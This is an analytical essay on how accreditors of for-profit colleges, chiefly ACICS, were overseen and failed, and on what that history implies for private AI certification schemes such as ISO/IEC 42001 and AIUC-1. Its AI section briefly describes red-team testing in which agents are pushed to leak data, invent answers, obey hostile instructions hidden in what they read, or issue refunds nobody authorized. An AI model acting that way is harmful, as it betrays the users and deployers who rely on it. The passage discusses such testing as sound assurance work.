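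ACICS named 22 ITT campuses to its honor roll between 2009 and 2011. Gary Carlson, an ITT vice president who retired from the company in late 2010, sat on the ACICS council from 2006 to 2011. The director of an ITT campus served on it from 2009 to 2014. Carlson told ProPublica that not everyone under investigation is guilty.

ACICS ordered ITT to show cause in April 2016, before any of the government cases had ended in a settlement or an admission. It evidently did not need either to demand answers from a large member, and could have done so years earlier. By 2016 ACICS's own position had changed, because the Department had just told ACICS of its concerns about the agency and a decision on ACICS's recognition was due.

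On August 17 ACICS extended the order. The Department then barred ITT from enrolling new students with federal aid. According to Yuma News Now's *Department of Education Bans ITT from Enrolling New Title IV Students*, it also told ITT to raise its financial guarantee from about $94 million to $247 million, or 40 percent of the aid ITT had received in 2015. ITT closed in September. The government canceled $3.9 billion in loans for ITT students.

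### ACICS's defense and its reforms

At the 2016 hearing, Bieda no longer insisted that ACICS had made no mistakes. He said it would have acted differently if it had known then what it knew now. But he also said that whenever ACICS learned of a state investigation, it had opened its own file and required the college to report on the case at least three times a year. He added that ACICS had given attorneys general large numbers of documents and that almost none of these officials had followed up with a question. He argued that the Department had changed its interpretation of the rules since it renewed ACICS's recognition in 2013.

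This last point has some merit. Porcelli agreed that past reviews had paid little attention to individual colleges. He had also been impressed by how ACICS responded when the Department criticized its weak standards for student achievement in 2011. ACICS raised the standards, and some colleges closed programs they expected to fail them. So its standards could change what colleges did, at least where colleges believed ACICS would enforce them.

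The 2016 reforms went further. ACICS stopped taking applications from new colleges, added a reviewer to each visit to try to confirm every reported placement, and began unannounced inspections. It created an ethics board on which two of the three members had to be outsiders, and required commissioners to resign if their colleges came under serious and sustained scrutiny for breaking its rules. It also surveyed students and staff before each visit, although the colleges sent out the surveys. The surveys for the first 30 or 40 visits brought in about 4,000 comments, some of which led to formal findings.

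ACICS had already started running an algorithm over colleges' annual data to flag suspicious placements, and the number of false placements had fallen sharply. Porcelli could not say whether the algorithm was catching the fraud or deterring colleges from trying it.

ACICS took most of its 2016 measures after the Department raised concerns with it that April. Miller doubted that one reviewer could telephone every graduate of a large campus in two or three days. Department staff thought the new standards were good, but one staff member said ACICS would need to hire 100 more people to put them into practice within a year. ACICS (2016) then fought the loss of its recognition in court, arguing that the process had been unlawful, which is a separate question from whether it had done its job. The U.S. Department of Education (2021) again found "significant and systemic noncompliance" five years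 after the reforms began.

### What the students' results can tell us

ACICS colleges had poor results by almost every measure. Miller cites a ProPublica analysis that put their graduation rate at 35 percent, 16 percentage points below the next national accreditor's colleges. The analysis also found that 60 percent of borrowers were not repaying their loans three years after leaving. In the Department's data, 82 percent of ACICS colleges fell in the bottom third nationally for loan repayment, and 62 percent fell in the bottom third for earnings ten years after enrollment. ACICS stood out much less on defaults, with about 21 percent of its borrowers defaulting within three years, compared with 20 percent at nationally accredited colleges in general and 12 percent at regionally accredited ones.

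None of these comparisons adjusts for students' backgrounds, which ACICS blamed for its colleges' results. More than half of their undergraduates belonged to underrepresented minorities, and many were working adults. Miller replies that race matters for loan default but that failing to complete a degree usually predicts default better. That doesn't answer the objection, because students with less money and more obligations are also less likely to finish.

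*Gainfully Employed?* (2019), by the economists Stephanie Cellini and Nicholas Turner, makes a fairer comparison. It matches students who sought certificates at for-profit colleges with similar students at public ones and compares how their earnings changed from before college to after. Afterward, the for-profit students earned about 11 percent less and were slightly less likely to have a job. So for-profit colleges probably served such students worse, on average. But the study compares types of college rather than accreditors, and even a strict accreditor could have weak colleges among its members.

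GAO's *Education Should Strengthen Oversight of Schools and Accreditors* (2014) used all the terminations and probations that accreditors reported between October 2009 and March 2014 to test whether colleges with worse student outcomes were more likely to be sanctioned. Regional accreditors were more likely to sanction colleges with low graduation rates, high dropout rates or high default rates, but national accreditors, the group that includes ACICS, were not. The share of students who were poor, Black, Hispanic, over 25 or part-time made no difference to these results. Both kinds of accreditor were more likely to sanction colleges with weak finances.

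This is the best evidence that something was wrong with the accreditors as well as the colleges, but it has limits. GAO pooled ACICS with the other national accreditors and did not count private monitoring as a sanction. Accreditors also use measures, such as job placement, that the Department does not collect. That may explain an odd feature of the result, which is that many national accreditors set numerical targets for student outcomes, which do little good if colleges can invent the figures, while regional accreditors mostly let colleges set their own targets.

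### Was control by members the cause?

Owners that dealt with two accreditors allow a more direct test of ACICS, because the company and much of its teaching were the same under both. ACCSC questioned Corinthian's placement figures in 2010, and there is no public record that ACICS did so before the collapse. Westwood College moved several campuses from ACCSC to ACICS in 2011. ACCSC's director told Congress that Westwood had openly said it was moving because it could not meet ACCSC's standards for student achievement. Kaplan also moved its nationally accredited campuses to ACICS after ACCSC and another accreditor had sanctioned some of them, though the owner's annual report does not give the sanctions as the reason. These moves also worsened ACICS's average results, since a lenient accreditor attracts colleges that would struggle to meet stricter standards.

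So ACICS was more lenient than a competent checker would have been with the same evidence. It is harder to show that its members' control caused this leniency. ACCSC had similar origins and funding, and colleges also controlled the regional accreditors, whose sanctions did track student outcomes. Even ACCSC did not withdraw accreditation from any Corinthian campus until after the Department had acted.

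Public bodies did not do obviously better. Arthur Keiser, a university chancellor on the committee, asked how many state agencies had withdrawn Corinthian's licenses before the federal government acted, and Porcelli believed none had. State officials did not depend on Corinthian's dues, so their inaction suggests that placement fraud was hard to prove, or that anyone responsible for closing a college with thousands of students would be reluctant to do it.

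Porcelli's own explanation was that ACICS had spent most of its history helping colleges improve and was poorly prepared for members that set out to deceive it. He added that some of its people had grown complacent and that the colleges had good lawyers. He also thought ACICS had deferred more to the big chains, though he said he could not prove it. Such deference would fit the agency's dependence on a few owners, whose executives sat on its council. It would also explain why ACICS had a worse record than ACCSC, which had the same kind of structure, but only if ACCSC depended less on large chains. Nobody at the hearing compared the two agencies' income.

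ACICS's records might settle the question, since they would show what the commissioners knew about Corinthian and why they renewed its campuses' accreditation. Miller asked for the records, and ACICS said it would need Corinthian's consent. The trustee in charge of the bankrupt company gave consent, but ACICS still refused.

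## How the government supervised the accreditors

ACICS could refuse a think tank's request for its records on Corinthian, but refusing the Department of Education was harder because ACICS needed the Department's recognition. The law required the Department to keep checking whether ACICS was still a reliable judge of quality.

### What recognition tests

An accreditor applies for recognition by explaining how it meets each of the Department's criteria and attaching evidence. *The Department's Recognition of the Accrediting Council for Independent Colleges and Schools* (2021), by the U.S. Department of Education Office of Inspector General, describes the steps that follow. Career staff read the application, observe some of the accreditor's work and send it a draft report, which it has at least 30 days to answer. NACIQI, the advisory committee, then hears from the staff, the accreditor and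 members of the public at an open meeting and makes its own recommendation. The Department, the House and the Senate each appoint six of the committee's 18 members. A senior Department official then decides whether to recognize the accreditor. The accreditor can appeal to the secretary of education and then go to federal court. If it wins recognition, it must apply again within five years.

The law requires an accreditor to have standards in ten areas, including student achievement, faculty, finances and recruiting. A first-time applicant must respond to more than 90 criteria about these standards and how it applies them. Since 2015, an agency seeking renewal has been allowed to respond to as few as 22 and attest that it has changed nothing that would violate the others. Staff examined ACICS on 34 criteria in 2016.

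Congress barred the Department from setting the standard for student achievement, and it limited NACIQI in a similar way. Miller explains that the committee looks less at the content of an accreditor's standards than at whether they exist and are applied consistently and rigorously. This makes it hard to fault an accreditor that applies low standards evenly, although in 2011 the Department did press ACICS to raise its standards.

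Reviewers also had little guidance on how much evidence was enough. The department's guidelines did not specify how many examples of enforcement an accreditor had to show, or whether its monitoring was adequate if it acted only after someone else had found a problem. One of the main complaints against ACICS was that it acted only then. The head of the accreditation staff told the Office of Inspector General that some criteria were "cut-and-dried" and others subjective.

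### The 1992 independence rule

In 1992, Congress ordered accreditors to separate from trade associations and to put members of the public on their boards. Congress wanted the boards to be less insular, according to the Center for American Progress.

In the Code of Federal Regulations (2018), "separate and independent" meant that the board or chief executive of a related trade association could not elect or select anyone on the body that made accreditation decisions or set accreditation policy. The accreditor also had to collect its dues separately from the association's and set its own budget.

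ACICS could meet all of these conditions while college executives kept control, because the rule restricted the trade association but not its member colleges. An executive whom the association could not appoint could still join the council by another route. The rule reserved only one-seventh of the seats for public members, which left 12 of the council's 15 seats for people from the colleges. Veterans Education Success calls it a contradiction that accreditors may claim to be separate and independent when college executives hold most of their board seats.

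The recognition rules were fairly strict about a public member's current ties. *Accreditation and Innovation* (2019), a text of those rules, excludes employees, owners, shareholders and consultants of any college that the agency accredits or that has applied to it, and their spouses, parents, children and siblings. It also excludes members of a related trade association. But the definition is written in the present tense, so a retired college executive with no remaining stake would apparently qualify.

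In 1992 it was reasonable to see the trade associations as the problem, because Senate investigators had just reported their ties to the accreditors. Separating the associations from the accreditors made it harder for a lobbying group to direct accreditation decisions. But it did little about the colleges' own interest in lenient decisions, which college executives on an accreditor's council share no matter who appoints them.

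### Five reviews of ACICS

Between 2011 and 2022 the Department completed five reviews of ACICS, with very different results.

| Year | Who reviewed ACICS | Criteria in question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Staff, NACIQI, senior official | 14 | Recognition continues, with a report due within a year |
| 2013 | Staff, NACIQI, senior official | None | Renewal for three years |
| 2016 | Staff, NACIQI, senior official, secretary | 21 | Recognition ends |
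| 2018 | Senior official, secretary | 2 | Recognition continues, with a year to comply |
| 2021–22 | Staff, NACIQI, senior official, deputy secretary | 7 | Recognition ends |

In 2013 the Department accepted ACICS's report as proof of full compliance and renewed its recognition. ACICS had promised two years earlier to start verifying job-placement rates, but it still had only a plan for doing so. Also in 2013, California sued Corinthian over its job-placement rates.

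The 2016 review began as a routine renewal. In March, officials in the under secretary's office, who were interested in Corinthian's accreditors, had the accreditation staff send ACICS extra questions in two parts. ACICS answered the first part in April and, after an extension, the second in mid-May, about five weeks before NACIQI was due to meet. The head of the accreditation staff had already warned the officials that his group could not read such a late submission in time, but they went ahead. According to *ACICS recognition reinstated* (2018), an article by the law firm Cooley, the unread material ran to 36,000 pages.

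Without it, the staff found that ACICS failed 21 criteria. They concluded that in many cases ACICS had known about misconduct at its colleges but had not dealt with it properly or enforced its own standards. NACIQI voted 10 to 3 to end ACICS's recognition, and the senior official agreed in September.

The rules allow an agency to keep its recognition if it can comply within 12 months. ACICS said it would fix most of its problems by August 2017, but Secretary John King did not believe it could comply in time. In December 2016 he found it in breach of at least five criteria, covering its standards and how it applied, monitored, enforced and reviewed them, and he withdrew its recognition.

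ACICS sued three days later. In March 2018 Judge Reggie Walton ruled that King had broken the law by ignoring the second set of answers. The U.S. Department of Education later said the judge thought the duty to read them was especially clear because the Department had relied on ACICS's "past track record". He sent the case back to the new secretary, Betsy DeVos, without deciding whether ACICS was a competent accreditor.

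The head of the accreditation staff told the Office of Inspector General that his group would have reached the same conclusions without the extra questions. If he was right, the Department could have avoided this defeat, because it lost in court over documents it hadn't needed to request. The officials who requested the documents had left the government by then, so the inspectors did not hear their side. According to staff, ACICS also contributed to the problem by not using the same material to answer their draft report, though it could have.

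DeVos restored ACICS's recognition in April 2018, backdated to the day King had ended it, while the Department reconsidered the case. She also stopped a separate review that staff had begun after ACICS applied as a new agency. Diane Auer Jones, the senior official, then reviewed the evidence without the accreditation staff or NACIQI, as the rules and the court's order permitted. She found ACICS met 19 of the 21 criteria. According to PBS's *Trump administration makes another move to revive the for-profit college industry*, she also thought ACICS had "likely" complied in December 2016. DeVos accepted her recommendation in November. ACICS had a year to show that its representatives were competent and that it controlled conflicts of interest, and had to report on four other criteria.

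Jones had more material than the staff did in 2016, including evidence of later reforms, so comparing the two reviews is an imperfect test of the criteria. But new evidence doesn't fully explain their different conclusions if ACICS already complied when King ended its recognition. Inspectors checked six of Jones's findings and found that the evidence she cited supported them. They did not assess evidence she had left out, and they warned that a review by one person depends on that person's interpretation.

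The last round of inquiries began with information from outside the government. In 2019 staff opened an inquiry after ACICS's public testimony and news coverage raised doubts about its finances and its review of two institutions. Staff opened a second inquiry in February 2020, after *USA Today* reported that it could find no students or faculty at Reagan National University, which ACICS had accredited. Counting the two reports that DeVos had required, there were four inquiries, and staff recommended termination in all of them.

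The U.S. Department of Education withdrew recognition from ACICS again in June 2021, after NACIQI had agreed with department staff on all but one finding. ACICS had failed seven criteria. It lacked adequate staff and money, trained evaluators, and effective standards for distance education. It also did not gather enough information on campus visits, analyze colleges' compliance independently, base its decisions consistently on its published standards, or monitor colleges well enough to spot problems.

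None of these seven criteria concerned control by members. Conflicts of interest had been one of the two failings in 2018, but by 2021 staff no longer counted them as a failing. The government eventually closed ACICS for doing its work badly, but never required it to stop college executives from running the council.

ACICS appealed, arguing that procedural defects and politics had tainted every review since 2016, according to Career Education Review's *ACICS Files Appeal to the Secretary of Education*. Its recognition did change with the party in power, ending under Obama, returning under Trump and ending again under Biden. But career staff and NACIQI, two-thirds of whose members Congress appoints, recommended termination both times ACICS lost recognition, and the only favorable decision of the period came from the review that did not include them.

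The secretary had recused himself, so Deputy Secretary Cindy Marten decided the appeal. She upheld the termination in August 2022, eleven years after the critical review of 2011. Her decision relied on criteria that included monitoring and the competence of ACICS's representatives, according to BestColleges' *Education Dept. Drops Embattled College Accreditor ACICS*. ACICS (2022) maintained that it had substantially complied with any reasonable reading of the rules, but it did not go back to court and announced that it would dissolve.

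### Why withdrawal was hard

Colleges depend on their accreditor's federal recognition, so the Department can't punish an accreditor without threatening its colleges and their students. The Congressional Research Service's *Department of Education's Withdrawal of Its Recognition of ACICS* put the number at risk in 2016 at about 600,000 students at some 900 locations. Hackett gives lower figures, around 300,000 students at 250 institutions, partly because she counted institutions rather than locations and included only undergraduates with federal aid.

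Miller feared that these numbers would protect ACICS. In Fortune's *This Watchdog of For-Profit Colleges Is in Danger of Getting Shut Down* (2016), he said that only the fear of its being "too big to fail" was saving it. The same article reports that ACICS had a similar problem with one of its own colleges. When ACICS moved in March 2016 to withdraw accreditation from Bristol University in California, citing academic failings, a federal judge stopped it on the ground that Bristol would have had to shut down.

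Federal law allows the U.S. Department of Education to let colleges keep receiving student aid for up to 18 months after their accreditor loses recognition, so that they can find another. Miller put the real period at about two years, because colleges can see the decision coming and start looking early. In 2016 the Department's *Education Department Establishes Enhanced Federal Aid Participation Requirements for ACICS-accredited Colleges* attached extra operating conditions to this grace period. Colleges might also have to provide a financial guarantee to cover the government's losses if they closed.

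ACICS had argued that withdrawing its recognition would hurt students. King replied that "students' interests are best served by proper application of the recognition criteria", according to the Southeast Missourian's *Accreditor of for-profit colleges loses appeal to stay alive*. He was weighing harm to students already enrolled against harm to those who would enroll later if a poor accreditor kept its recognition. The first group is easier to count and has more reason to complain, so any official would be tempted to delay.

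### Where the colleges went

The first grace period would have ended on June 12, 2018. DeVos restored recognition ten weeks earlier, so colleges that had found no other accreditor kept their federal money. The government therefore never found out how many colleges no other accreditor would accept.

In late 2018, ACICS had 97 member institutions, down from about 250 two years earlier. Its colleges received $930 million in federal aid in the 2017–18 award year, compared with $3.3 billion before the scandal. Roughly 70 colleges remained by June 2021, according to Kreighbaum's *Accreditor of Defunct Colleges Draws Closer to Biden Termination*. These totals do not separate colleges that moved to another accreditor from those that closed, so they cannot show whether students at the colleges that left were better off.

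The departures also weakened ACICS, which depended on members' fees. Staff faulted its administrative and financial resources in three of the four final inquiries, and the loss of members after 2016 had probably contributed to those problems. King's decision did lasting damage to the agency in this way, even though the court sent the decision back.

When Marten made her decision, 27 ACICS colleges with 3,800 students still received federal aid, Ferguson (2022) reports. ACICS counted 44 institutions, presumably because some did not take part in the aid programs. The 27 had 18 months, until February 2024, to find a new accreditor or lose the aid. Until then, according to Inside Higher Ed, they could enroll new students only if those students could finish by the deadline. This limit reduced the harm if a college found no accreditor, since few students would be left at the deadline, but it also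 made it harder for the college to survive the search.

By 2022, ACICS was clearly not too big to fail. Nearly 400,000 students had attended its colleges in 2016, and its remaining campuses that received federal aid had about 1 percent as many.

### Opening the door to new accreditors

Federal policy has since shifted toward bringing in new accreditors. Colleges had already gained more choice in July 2020, when the Department stopped tying the regional accreditors to fixed groups of neighboring states. On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order on accreditation. According to *The U.S. Department of Education's Proposal on Accreditation* (2026), a summary by the American Council on Education, the colleges' main lobbying group, the order sought to hold accreditors accountable for breaking the recognition criteria or pushing colleges into what the administration regards as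 unlawful discrimination. It also sought to have accreditors hold colleges to high-quality programs and intellectual diversity, and it told the Department to resume recognizing new accreditors.

The U.S. Department of Education thought the main obstacle for new accreditors was a rule that they must have made accreditation decisions for two years before applying for federal recognition. It also awarded nearly $15 million in grants to support new accreditors and help colleges obtain accreditation or switch agencies. In May 2026, a committee of negotiators agreed on new regulations, with the representatives of student borrowers and of veterans abstaining. The Department issued the final regulations on October 29, and they take effect on July 1, 2027.

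The new rule ends the two-year requirement. An agency can instead qualify to apply by adopting standards and procedures and receiving at least one application from a college or program (Spitalniak, 2026, *Final accreditation rule sets the stage for system overhaul*). The spring draft also required the agency to have accredited at least one college or program before gaining recognition. The old requirement was a crude safeguard, but it forced a new accreditor to find colleges that wanted its accreditation before that accreditation could bring them federal money, and it gave the Department a record to examine.

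Other changes are stricter, and several address failings seen at ACICS. The U.S. Department of Education's *Accreditation, Innovation, and Modernization* (2026) requires an accreditor to re-evaluate a college in more of the cases where another authority has acted against the college. This August proposal became the final rule without substantive changes. Members of the body that writes an accreditor's standards may not vote in the body that makes its decisions. Accreditors may no longer share staff or equipment with a related trade association, and the spring draft also ruled out offices in the same building. But the rule again defines independence mainly as distance from trade associations, and executives of accredited colleges can apparently still fill most of a board.

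Accreditors must also consider how colleges protect academic freedom and intellectual diversity, and cannot enforce diversity requirements that the administration considers illegal. *Trump Finalizes Accreditation Overhaul, Raising Concerns of Politicized Oversight* (Blake, 2026) reports the worry that this makes oversight political. The Department still can't control what colleges teach, but it can now refuse to recognize an accreditor that doesn't ask about these matters.

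### More choice or easier approval

Beltramini (2026) argues for competition by describing accreditation as a "closed loop" in which six established agencies alone control access to more than $100 billion a year. That overstates their control, because ACCSC and others can also give colleges access to federal aid, but a few agencies do oversee most traditional colleges. A college that finds its accreditor slow, expensive or hostile to a new kind of program has had few alternatives. The Department argues that the scarcity of new agencies shows how high the barriers were. The ACICS case adds another argument for competition, because the government could more easily close a bad accreditor if several good ones had room for its colleges.

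Many of the people starting new agencies come from the sector that ACICS oversaw. New America, a think tank that opposes the change, looked at three aspiring agencies in April 2025.

- The National Association for Academic Excellence had presented Anthony Bieda, who once led ACICS, as its executive director or co-founder, although his own profile called him a consultant. One of its commissioners had been president of Concorde Career Colleges, a for-profit chain that has faced fraud allegations.
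- A³STEP, which plans to accredit short courses in trades and coding, had a chairman who spent nearly 14 years at the Art Institutes, a for-profit chain that closed in 2023. A fellow board member had worked for ACICS. The agency intended to replace campus visits with virtual reviews and AI tools where it could.
- The American Academy for Liberal Education had given up federal recognition in 2010, after the Department found 45 breaches of its rules. Its president had been chief academic officer of a for-profit university.

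This doesn't prove that these people would be lenient. Bieda knew better than most why ACICS's methods had failed with large chains. But the chairman of A³STEP also said that accreditors put too much emphasis on retention and graduation rates, which are among the few measures that might help students avoid a bad college.

The traditional sector is building an alternative too. *College Accreditation Rule Finalized* (Henderson, 2026) reports that public university systems in Georgia, North Carolina, Texas and other states say they will move to a new accreditor backed by Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis. If those systems control its board, it will be a self-created accreditor, though its members will be public universities, which have no owners who could profit.

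The main fear about competition among accreditors is that colleges will shop for a lenient one. The new rule requires a college that wants to switch to submit its accreditation history and show reasonable cause. The secretary will accept the cause unless the college is trying to evade the law, avoid or delay oversight, or obtain aid dishonestly. The rule might have stopped Westwood College, which was open about its reason for leaving ACCSC. A college that hid its reason could cite cost or mission instead, and the Department would have to prove otherwise.

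When the U.S. Department of Education loosened its rules in 2019, it acknowledged that colleges with weak results "could find more lenient accrediting agencies". In 2026, it said that fairly few colleges had changed accreditors. This is only mildly reassuring, because colleges had few new agencies to choose from then. Switching accreditors can also do harm even when it is rare, because the college with the most to gain from it is one that its current accreditor is about to sanction.

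## Private certification schemes for AI systems

A college can change its accreditor but must choose one the Department of Education recognizes, whereas a company that wants a certificate for its AI can use any scheme its customers will accept. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, several bodies divide the four jobs. Under AIUC-1, one company does most of them, the startup Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which launched in July 2025.

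### ISO/IEC 42001

An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor checks whether a company has a management system for its AI, meaning a set of policies, responsibilities and routines for running that work, and whether the company follows it. The auditor does not try to break the model. Sensiba, an audit firm accredited to certify companies to the standard, says that the standard governs how an organization manages AI but does not measure whether a particular agent's safeguards work. Sensiba gains from pointing out this gap because it also sells audits against AIUC-1, but a company can indeed follow its procedures faithfully and still release a system that produces made-up answers. The regional college accreditors had a similar weakness once they began to judge each college by the mission it had set for itself.

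Besides Anthropic, holders of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates include KPMG Australia, which BSI certified, and Fieldguide (2026). Fieldguide sells AI software to audit and advisory firms and also holds an AIUC-1 certificate.

Publishing and auditing are not completely separate under the ISO standard, since BSI publishes the British edition and also sells audits against it. But BSI cannot loosen the text on its own, because ISO and its partner organization control the wording, and a company that distrusts BSI's audits can ask for a certificate from another auditor.

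A second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets rules for the certification bodies. iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* lists conflicts of interest, liability, financing and auditors' knowledge of AI among its topics. ANAB, the American accreditation body, had approved its first certification body for ISO/IEC 42001, Schellman, in September 2024, so the earliest certifiers began work before there was an international standard for what an AI auditor should know.

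Accreditation bodies such as ANAB and the UK's UKAS then check certifiers against these rules. India's accreditation body, NABCB, uses a form called the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), which now includes the ISO/IEC 42006 requirements. The certifier lists its documents and fills in its column of the checklist, and NABCB's assessors complete the rest and make a recommendation. Assessors can use such a review to confirm that a certifier has a policy on conflicts of interest, but they need other evidence to confirm that it ever fails an applicant.

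An AI company pays its certifier, and the certifier pays the body that accredits it. A strict certifier can therefore lose clients to a lenient one, as ACCSC lost Westwood College to ACICS. An accreditation body is under less pressure to be lenient, since it sells no certificates to AI companies and also approves certifiers for many other standards.

### AIUC-1

AIUC-1 applies to AI agents, which are programs that pursue a goal by taking actions, such as changing a customer's record, often without a person approving each step. It has about 50 requirements in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and harm to society.

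In July 2026, AIUC sent its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulation. The response gives the hypothetical example of an agent issuing a refund that nobody authorized. The safeguards against this are limits on which tools the agent can use and how much money it can move, and a record of every action. A tester then tries to push the agent into actions beyond its authority, a step that an ISO/IEC 42001 audit does not include.

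*Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025) describes the founders of AIUC. Rune Kvist, the chief executive, was the first product hire at Anthropic. Brandon Wang had founded a consumer underwriting business. Rajiv Dattani had been a partner at the consulting firm McKinsey and chief operating officer of METR, a nonprofit that tests leading AI models. Nat Friedman, a former head of GitHub, led a first investment round of $15 million, and Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, also invested. *AIUC $40m* (Neely, 2026) reports that the company had raised $40 million by September 2026.

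The founders explained their method on "Underwriting Superintelligence", an episode of the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution*, whose host is also an investor. They said they had met more than 500 people at companies that deploy AI and asked what worried them. The law firm Orrick, the Cloud Security Alliance and MITRE, an American research nonprofit, helped to develop the standard. A consortium of corporate security officers advises on it. This group had more than 60 members in February 2026, according to Schellman (2026), and more than 250 according to later announcements.

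Most of these officers work for companies that buy AI agents, so they have good reason to want strict rules. Kvist said the text had been easy to agree on, partly because much of the standard requires disclosure rather than specific practices. A bank and a shop can then each decide how much risk to accept. But a company can hardly fail a disclosure requirement, so the certificate's value depends heavily on the tests and on whether buyers read the report.

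### How a company gets an AIUC-1 certificate

Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) describes a certification process that usually takes four to eight weeks. AIUC's staff first compare the company's policies and safeguards with the standard and help it fix any gaps. AIUC then attacks the agent, trying to make it leak data, invent answers or obey hostile instructions hidden in the material it reads. The outside auditor then judges whether the evidence meets the standard, and AIUC reviews the results and issues the certificate.

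The developer pays a yearly fee, which the founders put broadly in the five- to six-figure range, for a certificate that lasts one year. Each quarter, the developer must accept new tests and AIUC updates the standard. *AIUC-1 Explained*, by Mindgard, a company that sells AI security testing, says the tests draw on more than 5,000 scenarios, many of them variations on the same attack.

Kvist said that in the first round an agent sometimes fails up to 25 percent of attacks of a certain kind, and that fixes often cut the failure rate by 90 percent, which would bring it from 25 percent to 2.5 percent. The figures are AIUC's own, but an improvement of this size would matter to customers, and an audit of policies alone might never have found the problem. The podcast's host raised a good objection based on a study. *The Attacker Moves Second* found that human attackers who could adapt to a defense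 eventually got past every defense tested. An agent repaired after one set of attacks may do much better on similar attacks without being much safer against new ones. Kvist replied that several rounds and quarterly updates help, but that when to stop is a judgment call that depends on how much assurance buyers will pay for.

Quarterly testing is still a clear advantage over ACICS's campus visits, which were years apart, but the test results have to affect the certificate. Mindgard says AIUC has published no procedure, such as a deadline for repairs, for an agent that fails a retest. A buyer should therefore ask for the latest results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

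### Who does which job

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the standard | ISO and its partner organization | AIUC, with advice from its consortium |
| Checks against it | Certification body | AIUC tests the agent, and an outside auditor reviews the evidence |
| Issues the certificate | Certification body | AIUC |
| Approves the checker | Accreditation body, such as ANAB or UKAS | AIUC approves the outside auditors |
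| Attaches a benefit | Customers | Customers, and AIUC through insurance |
| Pays for the check | The AI company | The AI company |

AIUC confirmed most of the entries in its column in its submission to the Financial Stability Board. It wrote that auditors accredited to AIUC-1 assess a company's controls, while AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate. It also disclosed a commercial interest in wider use of outside assurance, but did not mention in that disclosure that it also sells insurance.

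Schellman audits companies against both ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1. It answers to ANAB for the ISO/IEC 42001 audits, and ANAB earns nothing from the resulting certificates. For AIUC-1 audits it answers to AIUC, which has already helped the client prepare and tested the client's AI agent, and may want to sell the client an insurance policy.

Schellman says that it acts only as an independent assessor and never as a consultant. According to an AWS Marketplace listing by a consultant who prepares companies for AIUC-1, the scheme's impartiality rules bar auditing firms from preparing the companies they audit. The rule is sensible because an auditor who has helped build a safeguard will be slow to call it inadequate. But it does not cover AIUC, whose own staff help companies close gaps before AIUC tests the agent and decides whether to grant the certificate.

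Schellman was the only auditor in February 2026, but the number has grown quickly. Sensiba's later announcement also lists Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind. Sensiba has provisional approval until it completes a witness audit, in which the approving body observes an auditor at work. LRQA, a British certification company, has also partnered with AIUC. More auditors give clients more choice, and competition may lower prices, but clients can also look for a lenient auditor. AIUC's control over testing may help, because a client whose documents are reviewed leniently must still face the same technical tests.

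In October 2026 AIUC gained a partner with more authority, the AICPA. This professional body for American accountants governs SOC 2, a type of security report that business customers often request from software suppliers. The two organizations are offering a certification that they call the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). If the AICPA took over approving auditors, AIUC would no longer choose who checks its clients. But the AICPA would also have a conflict of interest, because it represents accountants and several of the firms that audit against AIUC-1 are accounting firms.

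### What the critics say

Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive who has also written about older security certificates, raises three concerns in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*.

He first points out that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which of its products to submit and what counts as part of them. KPMG's US firm announced that it was the first Big Four accounting firm with a certified AI capability. The certificate covers a single agent, aIQ Capture, which interviews the firm's own professionals about their expertise, according to CFO Dive. Certifying a single agent is legitimate, but a client might easily think the announcement covers much more of KPMG's AI. A KPMG representative said the certificate is evidence of rigor but doesn't eliminate risk.

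AIUC advised financial regulators that an assessment should record the exact system under review, including the versions of its models, its tools and its permissions, and that certain changes should trigger a reassessment. It also warned that certification does not assure that a particular deployment is safe. A buyer could reasonably judge AIUC-1 certificates by that advice.

Zeltser's second concern is that the vendor chooses its auditor. He says promises of "fast and easy" audits have already hurt the credibility of SOC reports, and that AIUC-1 auditors will compete for repeat business in the same way.

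Zeltser considers the chain of incentives the most important problem. AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance that the certificate makes possible. He compares this with credit rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. He also cites security researcher Zack Korman's view that combining these jobs creates a conflict of interest at every step.

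These are criticisms of the scheme's design. Neither man is reported to have found that AIUC passed an unsafe agent for financial reasons, and the scheme is too new to have a record like ACICS's. But the design matters most in the early years, when there are few results by which to judge the scheme.

### Would the losses fall on AIUC?

AIUC co-founder Kvist rejected the comparison with rating agencies on the podcast, arguing that Moody's had only trust at stake. He said AIUC's insurance business gives it "skin in the game" because claims would hurt the company if it certified dangerous agents. Insurance Journal (2025) quotes the company's plan to tie the price and availability of insurance to audit results, so that safer agents get better terms.

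Kvist and Dattani cite two precedents for this argument. One is the fire insurance company that Benjamin Franklin set up in Philadelphia in 1752, which by their account wrote building codes and sent inspectors into homes. The other is Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers funded to test electrical products. In both cases, insurers paid for the inspections and would have lost money if careless inspections had led to fires.

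Dattani said that AIUC would become a managing general agent, a business that designs and prices policies on behalf of insurers without using its own capital to pay claims. The insurers pay AIUC based on their profit from the policies, so it would earn much less or nothing after large losses. Mindgard, citing media reports, says that AIUC is not a licensed insurer and that one of its partners is Beazley, an established insurance company. AIUC's policies cover up to $50 million in losses, according to Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*. If an AI agent caused a loss that large, the partner insurers would pay the claim and AIUC would lose income.

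So AIUC keeps a real stake, but a much smaller one than "skin in the game" suggests. Whether that stake deters lenient decisions depends on the amounts. Let F be the fee for a certificate, B the performance pay AIUC would lose after a very large claim, and p the added chance of such a claim if AIUC certifies a weak agent. AIUC does better financially to refuse the agent only if p × B is greater than F. Suppose F is $100,000, which fits the founders' price range, and B is $1 million, which is only a guess. If p is 5 percent, certifying the agent costs AIUC an expected $50,000, half the fee it would lose by refusing. If p is 20 percent, the expected cost is $200,000 and AIUC does better to refuse.

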